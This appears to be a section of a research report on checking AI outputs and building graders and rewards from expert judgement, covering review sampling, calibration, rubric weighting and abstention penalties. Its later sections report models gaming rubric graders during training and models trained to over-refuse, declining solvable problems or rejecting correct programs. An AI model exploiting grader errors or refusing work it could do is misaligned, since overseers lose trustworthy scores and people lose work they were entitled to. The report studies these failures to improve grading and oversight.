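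A sample can also be too small to save money. Suppose lawyers pick 14 relevant documents at random and continue their review until it has turned up all 14. They can then be 95% confident of having found at least 80% of the relevant documents, because a review that had found only 80% would have a 4.4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of including all 14. But by the time the review includes the last of the 14, it will usually have found well over 80%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that a larger sample can let them stop after finding a smaller share of the relevant documents, so the right sample size depends on the cost of reviewing too much.

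If a company only wants to know whether its error rate exceeds a limit, it can stop checking outputs as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ham and colleagues designed a procedure that does this. For each output, it also chooses whether to use a cheap AI judge, a human, or the AI judge first and then a human if the AI's answer leaves enough doubt. In numerical tests, the procedure cost up to 39% less than using only humans or only AI, whichever was cheaper. It treats every human verdict as correct, which few organisations can count on.

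### Risk scores and AI flags for food assistance

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares ways of targeting reviews. SNAP is an American programme that helps low-income households buy food. State agencies decide how much each household receives, and under a 2025 law they must pay part of the benefit costs from October 2027 if their payment errors reach 6% of the benefits. An agency can lower its error rate by having experienced staff check cases before it pays, but it has too few staff to check every case in full.

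The simulation uses official audits from the 2024 fiscal year, which record each error that auditors found and its cause. It compares three approaches:

- **Risk scores.** A statistical model trained on earlier audits ranks cases by their chance of containing an error. Reviewers start at the top and search selected parts of each case, such as earned income.
- **AI flags.** A language model reads every case file and points to specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a pay stub. Reviewers check only these.
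- **Both.** Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

Of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, 27 started at or above the 6% limit.

| | Risk scores | AI flags | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions brought below 6% | 25 | 19 | 26 |
| Assumed time per check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | As for each type |
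| Assumed chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% | As for each type |

In the 25 jurisdictions where risk scores alone were enough, using them alone cost a median of seven times as much as the combined approach, which was cheaper in 22 of the 25.

No AI system read any case files for this study. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right. These assumptions account for much of the cost difference. Correcting an error through a flag takes

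5 / (0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 7.8 minutes

on average. An ordinary search takes at least 10 / 0.5 = 20 minutes per correction, even if every part of a case that reviewers search contains an error. If only one part in five does, it takes 100 minutes.

The AI's advantage shrank but did not disappear when Chohlas-Wood changed the assumptions one at a time. Risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much as the AI when ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time, and 4.2 times as much when checking a flag took ten minutes. But the study did not vary the share of flags that are right. If only one in five were right, each correction would take about 31 minutes, and the AI would lose much of its advantage.

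Research in mathematics gives some support to the assumption that a specific flag is easier to check than a whole case. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one model look for possible errors in a solution and then judge each one separately. On research-level problems, its score for telling good from bad was 0.90 when it judged specific errors and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions, where guessing would score 0.5. Across the benchmarks, this method left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, while rejecting few valid ones. These results come from models judging mathematics, so the gain may not be the same size for caseworkers.

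The simulation's result about what flags miss depends less on how fast reviewers work. With AI flags alone, eight jurisdictions stayed above the limit however much time reviewers spent, because an unreported job does not appear in the documents. Flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below the limit, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect. The District of Columbia stayed just above it under the combined approach, partly because reviewers did not search flagged cases for other errors. When they could do so, all 27 jurisdictions met the limit, though usually at a higher cost.

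The study probably makes the target look easier to reach than it is. The public audit data leave out ineligible households, so the starting error rates are generally a few percentage points below the official ones. Chohlas-Wood also used hindsight to choose the best parts of a case to search, and left out the cost of building the AI system.

### Using a model's confidence to decide what to check

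A model can also flag its own work by stating how confident it is. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested how much reviewing this could save in regulated finance. Four models performed six document tasks, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling an account balance, in three set-ups. In the first, they only did the task. In the second, they also had to cite their sources and state their confidence. In the third, they had to do all of this, then re-read and correct their work. Each of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up was run three times.

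In 57 of the 72, the system got one case entirely right in one run, which is about what a successful demonstration shows. Only 32 met a stricter standard based on accuracy of at least 99%, consistent answers, genuine citations and useful confidence scores. Of the 25 that passed only the single-run test, 22 fell short on accuracy. This is unsurprising, since a system with 90% accuracy has a 90% chance of passing a single trial.

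Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to check to leave errors in no more than 1% of it, choosing a confidence threshold on half of the cases and testing it on the other half.

| Set-up | Share to review | Stayed within the error limit | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| With sources and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
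| With self-checking as well | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

Both set-ups that used confidence exceeded the error limit in some combinations, and they differed by one combination out of 20, although the paper's abstract describes self-checking as the only set-up that failed to hold the limit. The plain set-up stayed within the limit every time because people reviewed everything, and the calculation evidently assumes that they caught every error.

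The 100% figure also follows from Ahuja's choice to let reviewers skip work only on the basis of stated confidence. A company could instead decide what to review by task. The models made no errors extracting fund terms in any set-up, but they were right only about 80% of the time when reconciling balances, so the company could check a small sample of the extractions and every reconciliation.

Confidence was fairly weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its average score was 0.63 without self-checking and 0.65 with it, below Ahuja's own standard of 0.70. On summaries of real filings it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. Most of the documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones, so a company should test confidence on its own work before it stops reviewing half of that work.

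Ahuja also found a mistake in the study's answer key by investigating a result that looked implausible. Because of the mistake, two models had been marked wrong for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. None of the automatic checks detected the problem.

### How far the limits in "The Verification Tax" apply

A company that relies on stated confidence needs to know how accurate it is. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that this gap becomes harder to measure as models improve. If a model has error rate ε and experts have labelled *m* of its outputs, the uncertainty in the worst case is roughly

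(*L* × ε / *m*)^(1/3)

where *L* limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence rises. For the model with one error in 1,000, setting *L* to 1 and labelling 3,000 outputs gives an uncertainty of 0.7 percentage points, seven times the error rate. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take a million labels. The formula describes how fast uncertainty shrinks and leaves out a constant, which Wang sets to 1, so these figures are only rough.

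Most companies have an easier problem. If the company only wants to know the error rate, ordinary sampling gives a margin of about

2 × √( ε × (1 − ε) / *m* ) ≈ 0.12 percentage points

with the same 3,000 labels. If it sorts outputs into two or three groups by confidence, it only has to estimate an error rate for each group. Wang's formula covers a gap that can vary at every level of confidence, and the paper accepts that uncertainty shrinks faster when a few numbers can describe the gap. It also shrinks faster when the company can choose which levels of confidence to sample. Wang's formula for that case, √(ε / *m*), gives about 0.06 points.

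Wang also argues that the effort needed to measure calibration can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a system. This does not apply to measuring the error rate of the final output, because a random sample of finished expense decisions is equally informative about that rate whether the software took two steps or twenty.

Two of Wang's results apply to companies. Wang finds that detecting poor calibration requires at least about 1/ε labels, which agrees with the simpler arithmetic of rare errors. Wang also proves that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error without knowing any right answers, so a model grader can't replace a sample marked by experts. But Wang's claim that self-evaluation provides "zero information" is about calibration error. The models' confidence did help predict which answers were right, so a company can still use it to choose which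 answers to review.

### Checking part of a long document

Reviewers often check a few statements in a long report and trust the rest if those are right. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much this tells them. If a document contains *n* claims, *f* of them false, and a reviewer checks *b* at random, the chance of missing every false claim is

C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

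where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. With two false claims and five checks, this is 22% for a document of 10 claims and 88% for one of 80.

Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking there is an even chance that the document is entirely correct, and that a bad document would contain two false claims. If five checks find nothing wrong, the probability that the document is correct rises to

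0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22) ≈ 82%

for the short document, but only to 53% for the long one. Five checks are therefore almost worthless for the long document.

| Claims in the document | Checks needed to be 80% sure | Checks needed to be 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |

A reviewer learns less from a quick look at a long report as the model improves, because a fixed number of checks reveals less when errors are rarer. If a fifth of the claims in a bad document are false, five checks that find no errors raise the probability that an 80-claim document is correct from about 50% to 76%. They would raise it less if fewer of the claims were false.

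Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures with documents assembled from claims they already knew to be true or false. This mainly tests the arithmetic, because the simulated reviewer chose claims at random and never misjudged one. A real doctor would check the doses before the patient's hobbies and might find the serious errors sooner, but would also miss some errors. A reviewer who checks all 80 claims but catches each false one only 60% of the time would miss both false claims with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so a clean result would make the document only 86% likely to be correct.

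### What measured time savings leave out

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) argues that claims about time saved should also count the errors that reach the customer. The title comes from the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

Lijo's measure is the *break-even defect cost*:

minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

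In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 0.245 more errors, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting an error took less than about 47 minutes (11.5 / 0.245).

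The time AI saves can be uncertain. Lijo re-analysed data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, on 16 experienced programmers who completed 246 tasks, some with early-2025 AI tools and some without. AI increased the average time by 19% or 24%, depending on the type of average. No programmer did the same task both ways, so the data can only narrow the share of tasks on which AI helped to between 3% and 82%.

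Review also limits how much time any model can save. In *GDPval*, reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, compared with 404 for doing the task. Reviewing every output would therefore limit the speed-up to about 3.7 times, even if the model produced perfect work instantly.

### How long to check a single draft

The rule for when to stop reviewing also applies within one draft. Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one important error, with probability *q*, and that the time needed to find it follows an exponential curve with an average of κ minutes. Finding the error saves *c* − *R* minutes, where *c* is its cost if it gets through and *R* is the cost of repairing it. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average, which happens after

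κ × ln( *q* × (*c* − *R*) / κ )

minutes. Lijo's example uses an error that takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to put right later.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | None | 0.1% |

Until the error rate falls below 0.85%, reviewers check less when the model improves, so a better model saves checking time but does not reduce the errors that get through. At one error in 1,000 drafts, checking is worthwhile only if the loss from an error exceeds about 84 hours of work. Before it stops checking, a company needs 352 checked drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

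Trusting the model too much causes a larger loss than trusting it too little. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, but misses enough extra errors that the overall loss is 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes. These figures depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that for any curve, excessive trust never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors.

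Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs of nine figures each, some of which contained one deliberate mistake. The instructions set the time for each check at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 600 minutes, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing. It checked every figure when the rate was 10% or more, and it checked nothing in three out of four reviews when the rate was 2%.

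In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the instructions said 3%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and missed nine errors. The reviewer missed none when the instructions gave the true rate. With the understated rate, checking took 21 fewer minutes per brief, using the stated time values, but the missed errors added an average of 135 minutes.

A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the figure unverified but checked nothing. The test was narrow, covering one model with explicit prices in its instructions, and human reviewers may respond differently. But companies that use one model to check another can run into the same problem, and they would do better to measure the error rate than to add a warning.

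## Turning expert judgement into a grader and a reward

Experts can estimate how often a model goes wrong by reviewing a sample of its work, but training the model requires a score for every attempt it makes. Even a short training run can involve thousands of attempts, too many for experts to mark. A company therefore has to build a grader from its experts' existing corrections, their decisions on disputed cases and the costs they have assigned to mistakes.

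### From corrections to criteria

Suppose a hospital wants to score the notes that an AI scribe drafts. It sorts a few hundred expert corrections by reason, then works out what a grader would have to check to catch each kind of fault.

| What the doctors supplied | What the hospital does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor deletes "start aspirin", which she never ordered | Writes a criterion | "The note lists no treatment that the doctor did not order" |
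| Doctors often add how long a symptom has lasted, which the patient had said | Writes a criterion | "The note gives the duration of the main symptom if the patient stated it" |
| A doctor adds an X-ray result that the scribe never received | Leaves it out | No criterion |
| Doctors disagree over whether to record a talk about home safety, and the head of department decides | Turns the decision into a rule | "The note mentions home safety if the doctor raised it" |
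| Doctors still disagree over how much family history to include | Excludes the point from the score | No criterion |
| Doctors consider an invented treatment ten times as harmful as a missing duration | Sets the weights | 10 and 1 |

The hospital can test the rubric before training a model. It takes pairs of old drafts that doctors have already compared and counts how often the rubric scores the doctors' preferred draft higher. When it doesn't, the rubric may lack a criterion or give one the wrong weight.

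Weights should be checked even when there are only two, because they can give the same score to answers that aren't equally good. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide gives the example of a model that answers customers' questions about a company's security. One grader checks the verdict (yes, no or needs review), another scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and each counts for half. A right verdict with a wholly invented explanation therefore scores 0.5, and so does a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation. A company that could lose a customer over a false "yes" would probably not consider those answers equally good.

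### Expert criteria in law and finance

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 lawyers and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria for marking the answers. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria. For each criterion, the expert picks one of six severity levels and then a weight within that level. Weights of 8 to 10 are for requirements an answer must meet to pass, and weights of −8 to −10 are for errors that make it invalid, harmful or unethical. One task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets after a market shock without forced sales. An answer earns 10 points for defining the liquidity ratio correctly and 7 for explaining how to exchange weaker collateral for stronger.

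The score for an answer is

sum of the weights of all criteria it meets / sum of the positive weights

so each error it commits subtracts points. Suppose the positive weights for a task add up to 100. An answer that meets every positive criterion but also commits an error weighted −10 scores 0.90, although the scale defines such an error as one that makes the answer invalid.

Other experts reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. Experts agreed less when they applied the criteria. Two who marked answers to 101 tasks had a kappa of 0.589, and a model grader, o4-mini, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.603). Even good criteria evidently leave room for judgement, perhaps partly because some test several things at once. Experts were told to test one thing per criterion, but a sample criterion worth 10 points requires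 an answer to state all four steps of a plan, so a marker who sees three of them has to choose between 10 points and none.

The best of the 20 models tested in 2025 scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, and newer models have come out since.

### Weights and gates

Suppose the hospital's rubric has nine ordinary criteria worth 1 point each and one critical criterion, about invented treatments, worth 5. Draft A, which contains the invented aspirin, fails only the critical criterion and scores 9/14, or 0.64. It outscores Draft B, which passes the critical criterion and three others for 8/14, or 0.57.

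If the critical criterion has weight *w*, A scores 9/(9 + *w*) and B scores (*w* + 3)/(9 + *w*), so B wins when *w* is above 6. For every draft that passes the critical criterion to beat every draft that fails it, *w* has to be above 9.

The order at a weight of 5 is right if doctors consider an invented treatment no worse than five omissions, because B has six omissions. But this hospital's doctors consider an invented treatment as bad as ten, so the hospital should use a weight of 10.

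A *gate* is a stricter rule that gives zero to any draft that fails a critical criterion. The table adds a draft C, which fails the critical criterion and six others.

| Draft | Weight 5 | Weight 7 | Weight 10 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails only the critical criterion | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0 |
| B: passes it and three others | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| C: fails it and six others | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 |

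The gate puts B ahead of A but no longer distinguishes A from C, which matters in training. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt scores zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task, even if some attempts are much better than others.

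With eight attempts per task, the chance that all of them fail the gate is (1 − *s*)⁸, where *s* is how often the model passes the critical criterion. If it passes half the time, this almost never happens. If it passes 10% of the time, 43% of the groups of eight are wasted, and at 1%, 92% are. OpenAI similarly warns that training cannot improve a model that never succeeds at a task. A gate also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a model grader wrongly fails 5% of sound drafts on each of three critical criteria, and its mistakes are independent, one sound draft in seven will score zero.

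Nor does a gate forbid the failure, since a draft can lose only the points it would otherwise have earned. Suppose a model always passes the critical criterion and seven of the nine others, for 12/14. It then picks up a habit, such as listing every drug anyone mentions, which earns one more point on each note but leads to an invented treatment in 5% of them. Its average score under the gate becomes

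0.95 × 13/14 ≈ 0.88

which is higher than the 0.86 it had before, so training encourages the habit. It would do so at any failure rate below 7.7%. If a critical failure scored −2 instead of 0, the limit would fall to about 2.4%.

A hospital could therefore train with a heavy weight or a negative score, since both preserve the difference between A and C, and use the gate for evaluation, where that difference doesn't matter.

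### How penalties change what a model attempts

A model can also avoid a negative score by declining the task and passing it to a person. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *c* and declining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

on average. This is above zero when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

*TIAR* (2026) derives the rule for when *c* is 1, which is that the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If *c* is 9, that probability must be more than 90%.

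Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 600 of them, an 80% chance on 300 and a 40% chance on 100. If it knows these chances and maximises its score, the results are as follows.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 810 | 90 | 100 |
| 9 | 90% | 570 | 30 | 400 |
| 30 | 97% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

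Suppose a wrong answer does about as much harm as five right ones do good, but an organisation sets the penalty at 30 to be safe. Its model would then be useless. With a penalty of 5, the model would need 83% confidence to answer. It would answer the first 600 questions, getting 570 right and 30 wrong, which would be worth 570 − 5 × 30 = 420 right answers to the organisation.

Declining usually has a cost too, since somebody else has to do the work. If it costs *d*, the threshold falls to (*c* − *d*) / (1 + *c*). *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested a penalty for needless refusals on models that should decline only unanswerable questions. Without the penalty, the model was best at recognising those questions, but it also refused many it could have answered. A penalty of 1 prevented more of these needless refusals than a penalty of 0.5, and the model remained good at declining unanswerable questions.

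The threshold also assumes that the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it can't, the best choice depends on its overall accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time does best to decline everything once the penalty exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar effect when they rewarded declining instead of penalising errors. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems, and it was right about 70% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, saying "I don't know" has a higher average reward than answering if its reward is more than 70% of the reward for a right answer. When the reward for declining was high enough, the model ended up answering no more than a fifth of the test problems, so it declined many that it could have solved. This never happened when answering had the higher average reward.

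A model in this state has trouble recovering because, when it refuses on every attempt at a problem, the attempts score the same and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and presents it as a caveat to proposals that tests penalise errors.

One remedy is to start with a lenient reward and tighten it later. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on logic puzzles, where the model could take a guaranteed reward for an unproved claim or try to prove the opposite, which earned a reward only if the proof was valid. When they started with a high reward for proofs and later lowered it, the model still gave the honest verdict in at least 67% of the cases where the unproved claim was false. When they used the lower reward from the start, this share fell to between 4% and 15%, and was no higher than 47% at the end of training.

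Rewarding a model too much for finding errors can lead it to reject correct work. The same researchers trained two models to judge whether computer programs were correct or had a bug, and rewarded them for each bug they could demonstrate. When the average reward for trying to show a bug was three times the reward for saying "correct", the models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. An organisation that rewards its expense software too much for finding bad claims should expect it to reject good ones as well.

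A different approach is to have the model always answer and state its confidence, *q*. The reward is then

*a* × *r* − *b* × (*q* − *r*)²

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *a* and *b* are weights. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and the model is right 70% of the time, stating 70% costs it 0.21 on average and stating 100% costs 0.30, so accurate confidence pays. The organisation can apply its own threshold afterwards, and change it without retraining the model. The weight on being right has to be the larger one. A model that states its true confidence earns *p* × (*a* − *b* × (1 − *p*)) on average. If *b* is larger than *a*, this is negative for hard questions, and the model could do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of zero.

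Training a model for one particular penalty can work better than applying a threshold outside the model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained this way did better than an outside threshold when penalties were high. A single model given the penalty in its input responded to it only weakly. An organisation with one stable, very expensive kind of error may therefore do better to train for it directly.

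### Disputed cases in a reward

The rewards described so far depend on knowing which answers are right. Suppose expense software has to approve or reject a claim that three of five auditors would approve. An organisation can treat this case in four ways when it trains the software.

| Treatment | Reward for approving | Reward for rejecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the majority's verdict | 1 | 0 | 1 |
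| Pay the share of experts who agree | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Use the majority's verdict at a fifth of the weight | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Exclude the case | None | None | None |

Training on the majority label pushes the model as hard on a disputed case as on a unanimous one. Rewarding each decision by the share of experts who agree with it has the same effect here as giving the majority label a lower weight, because training responds only to the difference in reward between attempts. It also doesn't teach the model that the case is disputed. If 60% of experts would approve a type of claim and the model approves such claims with probability *x*, its average reward is 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*), which is highest when it approves all of them.

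In many systems, moving the rewards for a disputed case closer together doesn't even weaken its effect on training. Standard GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's scores vary. With four approvals and four rejections, rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so each attempt ends up at +1 or −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same result. An organisation that wants a disputed case to count for less has to reduce the size of that case's training step after this division.

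Excluding disputed cases avoids teaching the model a view that the experts do not share, but the model then gets no practice on such cases and its behaviour on them is unpredictable. A fifth possibility is to reward referral to a person. If the reward for referral is 0.8, the software maximises its reward by referring every claim on which fewer than 80% of auditors would agree. To do this it must recognise disputed cases, and the attempts to predict disputes in HealthBench suggest that would be difficult.

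How a disputed case is treated should depend on why the experts disagree. If the dissenters made slips, using the majority's verdict is reasonable. If a fact is missing or a rule is unclear, that is worth fixing first, through adjudication if necessary. OpenAI likewise advises companies to revise or reframe a task if careful experts with the same information reach different answers. If the experts hold different views and nobody has the authority to decide, excluding the case from training is the safest choice, but it should stay in the evaluation with all the verdicts.

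### Dropping outputs on which graders disagree

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested a form of exclusion, but for disagreement between model graders. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with medical and scientific rubrics. The choice of grader alone made a large difference. Across five graders using the same rubrics, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training.

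The researchers then used two graders together, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each grader rated every attempt from 1 to 5, and the rating with the higher confidence counted for more. If the two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points in medicine or 1.6 in science, the researchers replaced the attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group, so that it had no effect on training. They tested the science models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

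| Reward | Medicine (HealthBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single grader | 0.339 | 0.406 |
| Two graders, nothing dropped | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| Two graders, disagreements dropped | 0.364 | 0.412 |

In medicine, the two-grader model with dropping did better than models trained with either grader alone on all seven HealthBench themes. In science, its advantage over the best single-grader model was not statistically significant. It gained 8.6 percentage points over the untrained model in physics, while the model trained with GPT-4o-mini alone gained 11.2. It gained 0.9 points in chemistry and 11.6 in biology, but the test had only 19 biology questions.

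The averages also hide a drop in scores on questions that HealthBench classes as emergencies, where errors are likely to be serious. All seven trained models in the detailed comparison scored 1 to 6 points lower than the untrained one on these questions.

Dropping too many attempts lowers the score. In a test with Gemini and DeepSeek as the graders, dropping 5% of the medical attempts raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 14% lowered it to 0.251, below the untrained model's 0.266 on the same questions. Dropping 2% also lowered it, to 0.273, which is hard to explain unless scores vary a good deal between training runs. The published error margins for HealthBench account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, so some of the gain in medicine may be due to chance. The science results are averages over five runs.

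Liu and colleagues' best setting in science dropped about 24% of attempts, compared with 5% in medicine. They suggest that there is more disagreement over what makes a good answer in science. But the graders also differed (DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini in science, Gemini and DeepSeek in medicine), and this may explain the gap instead.

These disagreements also differ from disputes between experts. In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, the researchers had dropped about a quarter of the 25,600 attempts they examined. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of the dropped attempts. In one, the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The answer said overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Two ethicists might well disagree about the case, but the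 rubric already specified which position the answer had to take, and GPT-4o-mini failed to apply it.

If one grader is nearly always the more lenient, it needs stricter instructions or should be replaced. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini's ratings alone as the reward and DeepSeek's only to decide which attempts to drop, the score rose only from 0.339 to 0.342. They also warn that this filtering may remove attempts in which only one grader detected something dangerous. An organisation that uses the method should have an expert review some of the dropped attempts.

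### Expert labels at Bridgewater

Some tasks need no rubric, because the grader can compare the model's answer with an expert's label. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes such a project at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Five members of Bridgewater's AIA Labs wrote it.

The project covered six tasks in which investors sort what they read. In one, the model decides whether a news article matters to an investment professional. An article about Donald Trump's threat of new tariffs on China matters, but one about his claim to Greenland does not. Investors find such decisions easy but struggle to explain them. General models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were right about 50% of the time with a simple prompt, and about 75% of the time with instructions the experts had written. The investors wanted at least 80%.

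Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and many were wrong. It then trained a model on those labels and had it relabel the same documents. Where the model's label differed from the original, an investor decided the correct label. This saved a great deal of expert time, but like any flagging tool, it can miss errors. If the outside labellers consistently made the same mistake, the model would have learned it, its labels would have matched theirs, and no investor would have seen the documents.

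The team trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%, and three changes took it to 84.7%:

- It trained on one task at a time in rotation, instead of mixing the tasks in each batch.
- It used a training objective called CISPO, with limits on how strongly individual attempts could change the model.
- It reduced the reward when the model's answers drifted away from those of a "teacher", an earlier version of itself. Every 20 steps the current model became the teacher, but only if it had reached a new high on a validation set.

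When any one of these changes was left out, accuracy was between 72% and 75%, about the same as with none of them. The account does not explain why the changes helped only together.

The best general model scored 78.2% on the same test, so the trained model made about 30% fewer mistakes. It also cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The team kept its test documents out of training, but the account doesn't include the number of test documents or how often two investors agreed on a label. The scoring counts all mistakes equally, although missing an important article may be worse for an investor than reading a dull one. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison is not independent, because both companies have something to sell. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service Bridgewater used to train the model.

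### How training exploits a grader

Checking whether an answer matches a label is a simple comparison, but a model that applies a rubric to a long answer makes mistakes. Training on its scores also reinforces answers that score highly only because the grader was wrong, and the model being trained may write more of them as training continues.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) documented this at the data company Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking the answers against rubrics. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. During training, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

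In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them, as might happen with PRBench's four-step criterion. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the rest, the answer was on the right subject but did not make the required point.

The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but GPT-4o-mini's scores did not decline. This is a problem for any system that uses the training grader to choose the final model. OpenAI's service, for example, keeps the three versions with the highest validation reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, that reward always peaked at or near the end of training, so the rule would have kept some of the worse versions.

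A better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, helped a lot. Of the new credits it gave, 15 to 21% in medicine and 19 to 28% in science were wrong, and the share did not grow. But even an accurate grader can only apply the rubric it has. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers to the original's when they compared them using the rubric, but preferred the original's when they compared them without it.

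*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Graders with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while graders without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a statement about blood volume in pregnancy. A longer answer with more claims meets more of these criteria and loses little if some of the claims are false.

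A hospital could easily build the same fault into its own rubric. If it bases the criteria mainly on what doctors add to drafts, the model will learn to add things, so the hospital also needs criteria based on what doctors delete. Length is easier to control. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for long answers cut their length from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose slightly.

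An evaluation with the same criteria and grader as the reward would have shown steady improvement in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. An organisation should therefore keep some criteria out of the reward and use them only for evaluation, for example checking every statement against the source or asking which draft a doctor would rather sign. Critical criteria, such as not inventing treatments, have to stay in the reward because the model must learn them, but the organisation can at least use a different grader to evaluate them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps, once with the training grader and once with a stronger model from another company. Training should stop if the first score rises while the second falls.

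### A held-out set marked by experts

Other model graders may share the training grader's weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as their strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. The most reliable check is therefore to have experts judge the results on a *held-out set*, tasks that the organisation keeps out of training.

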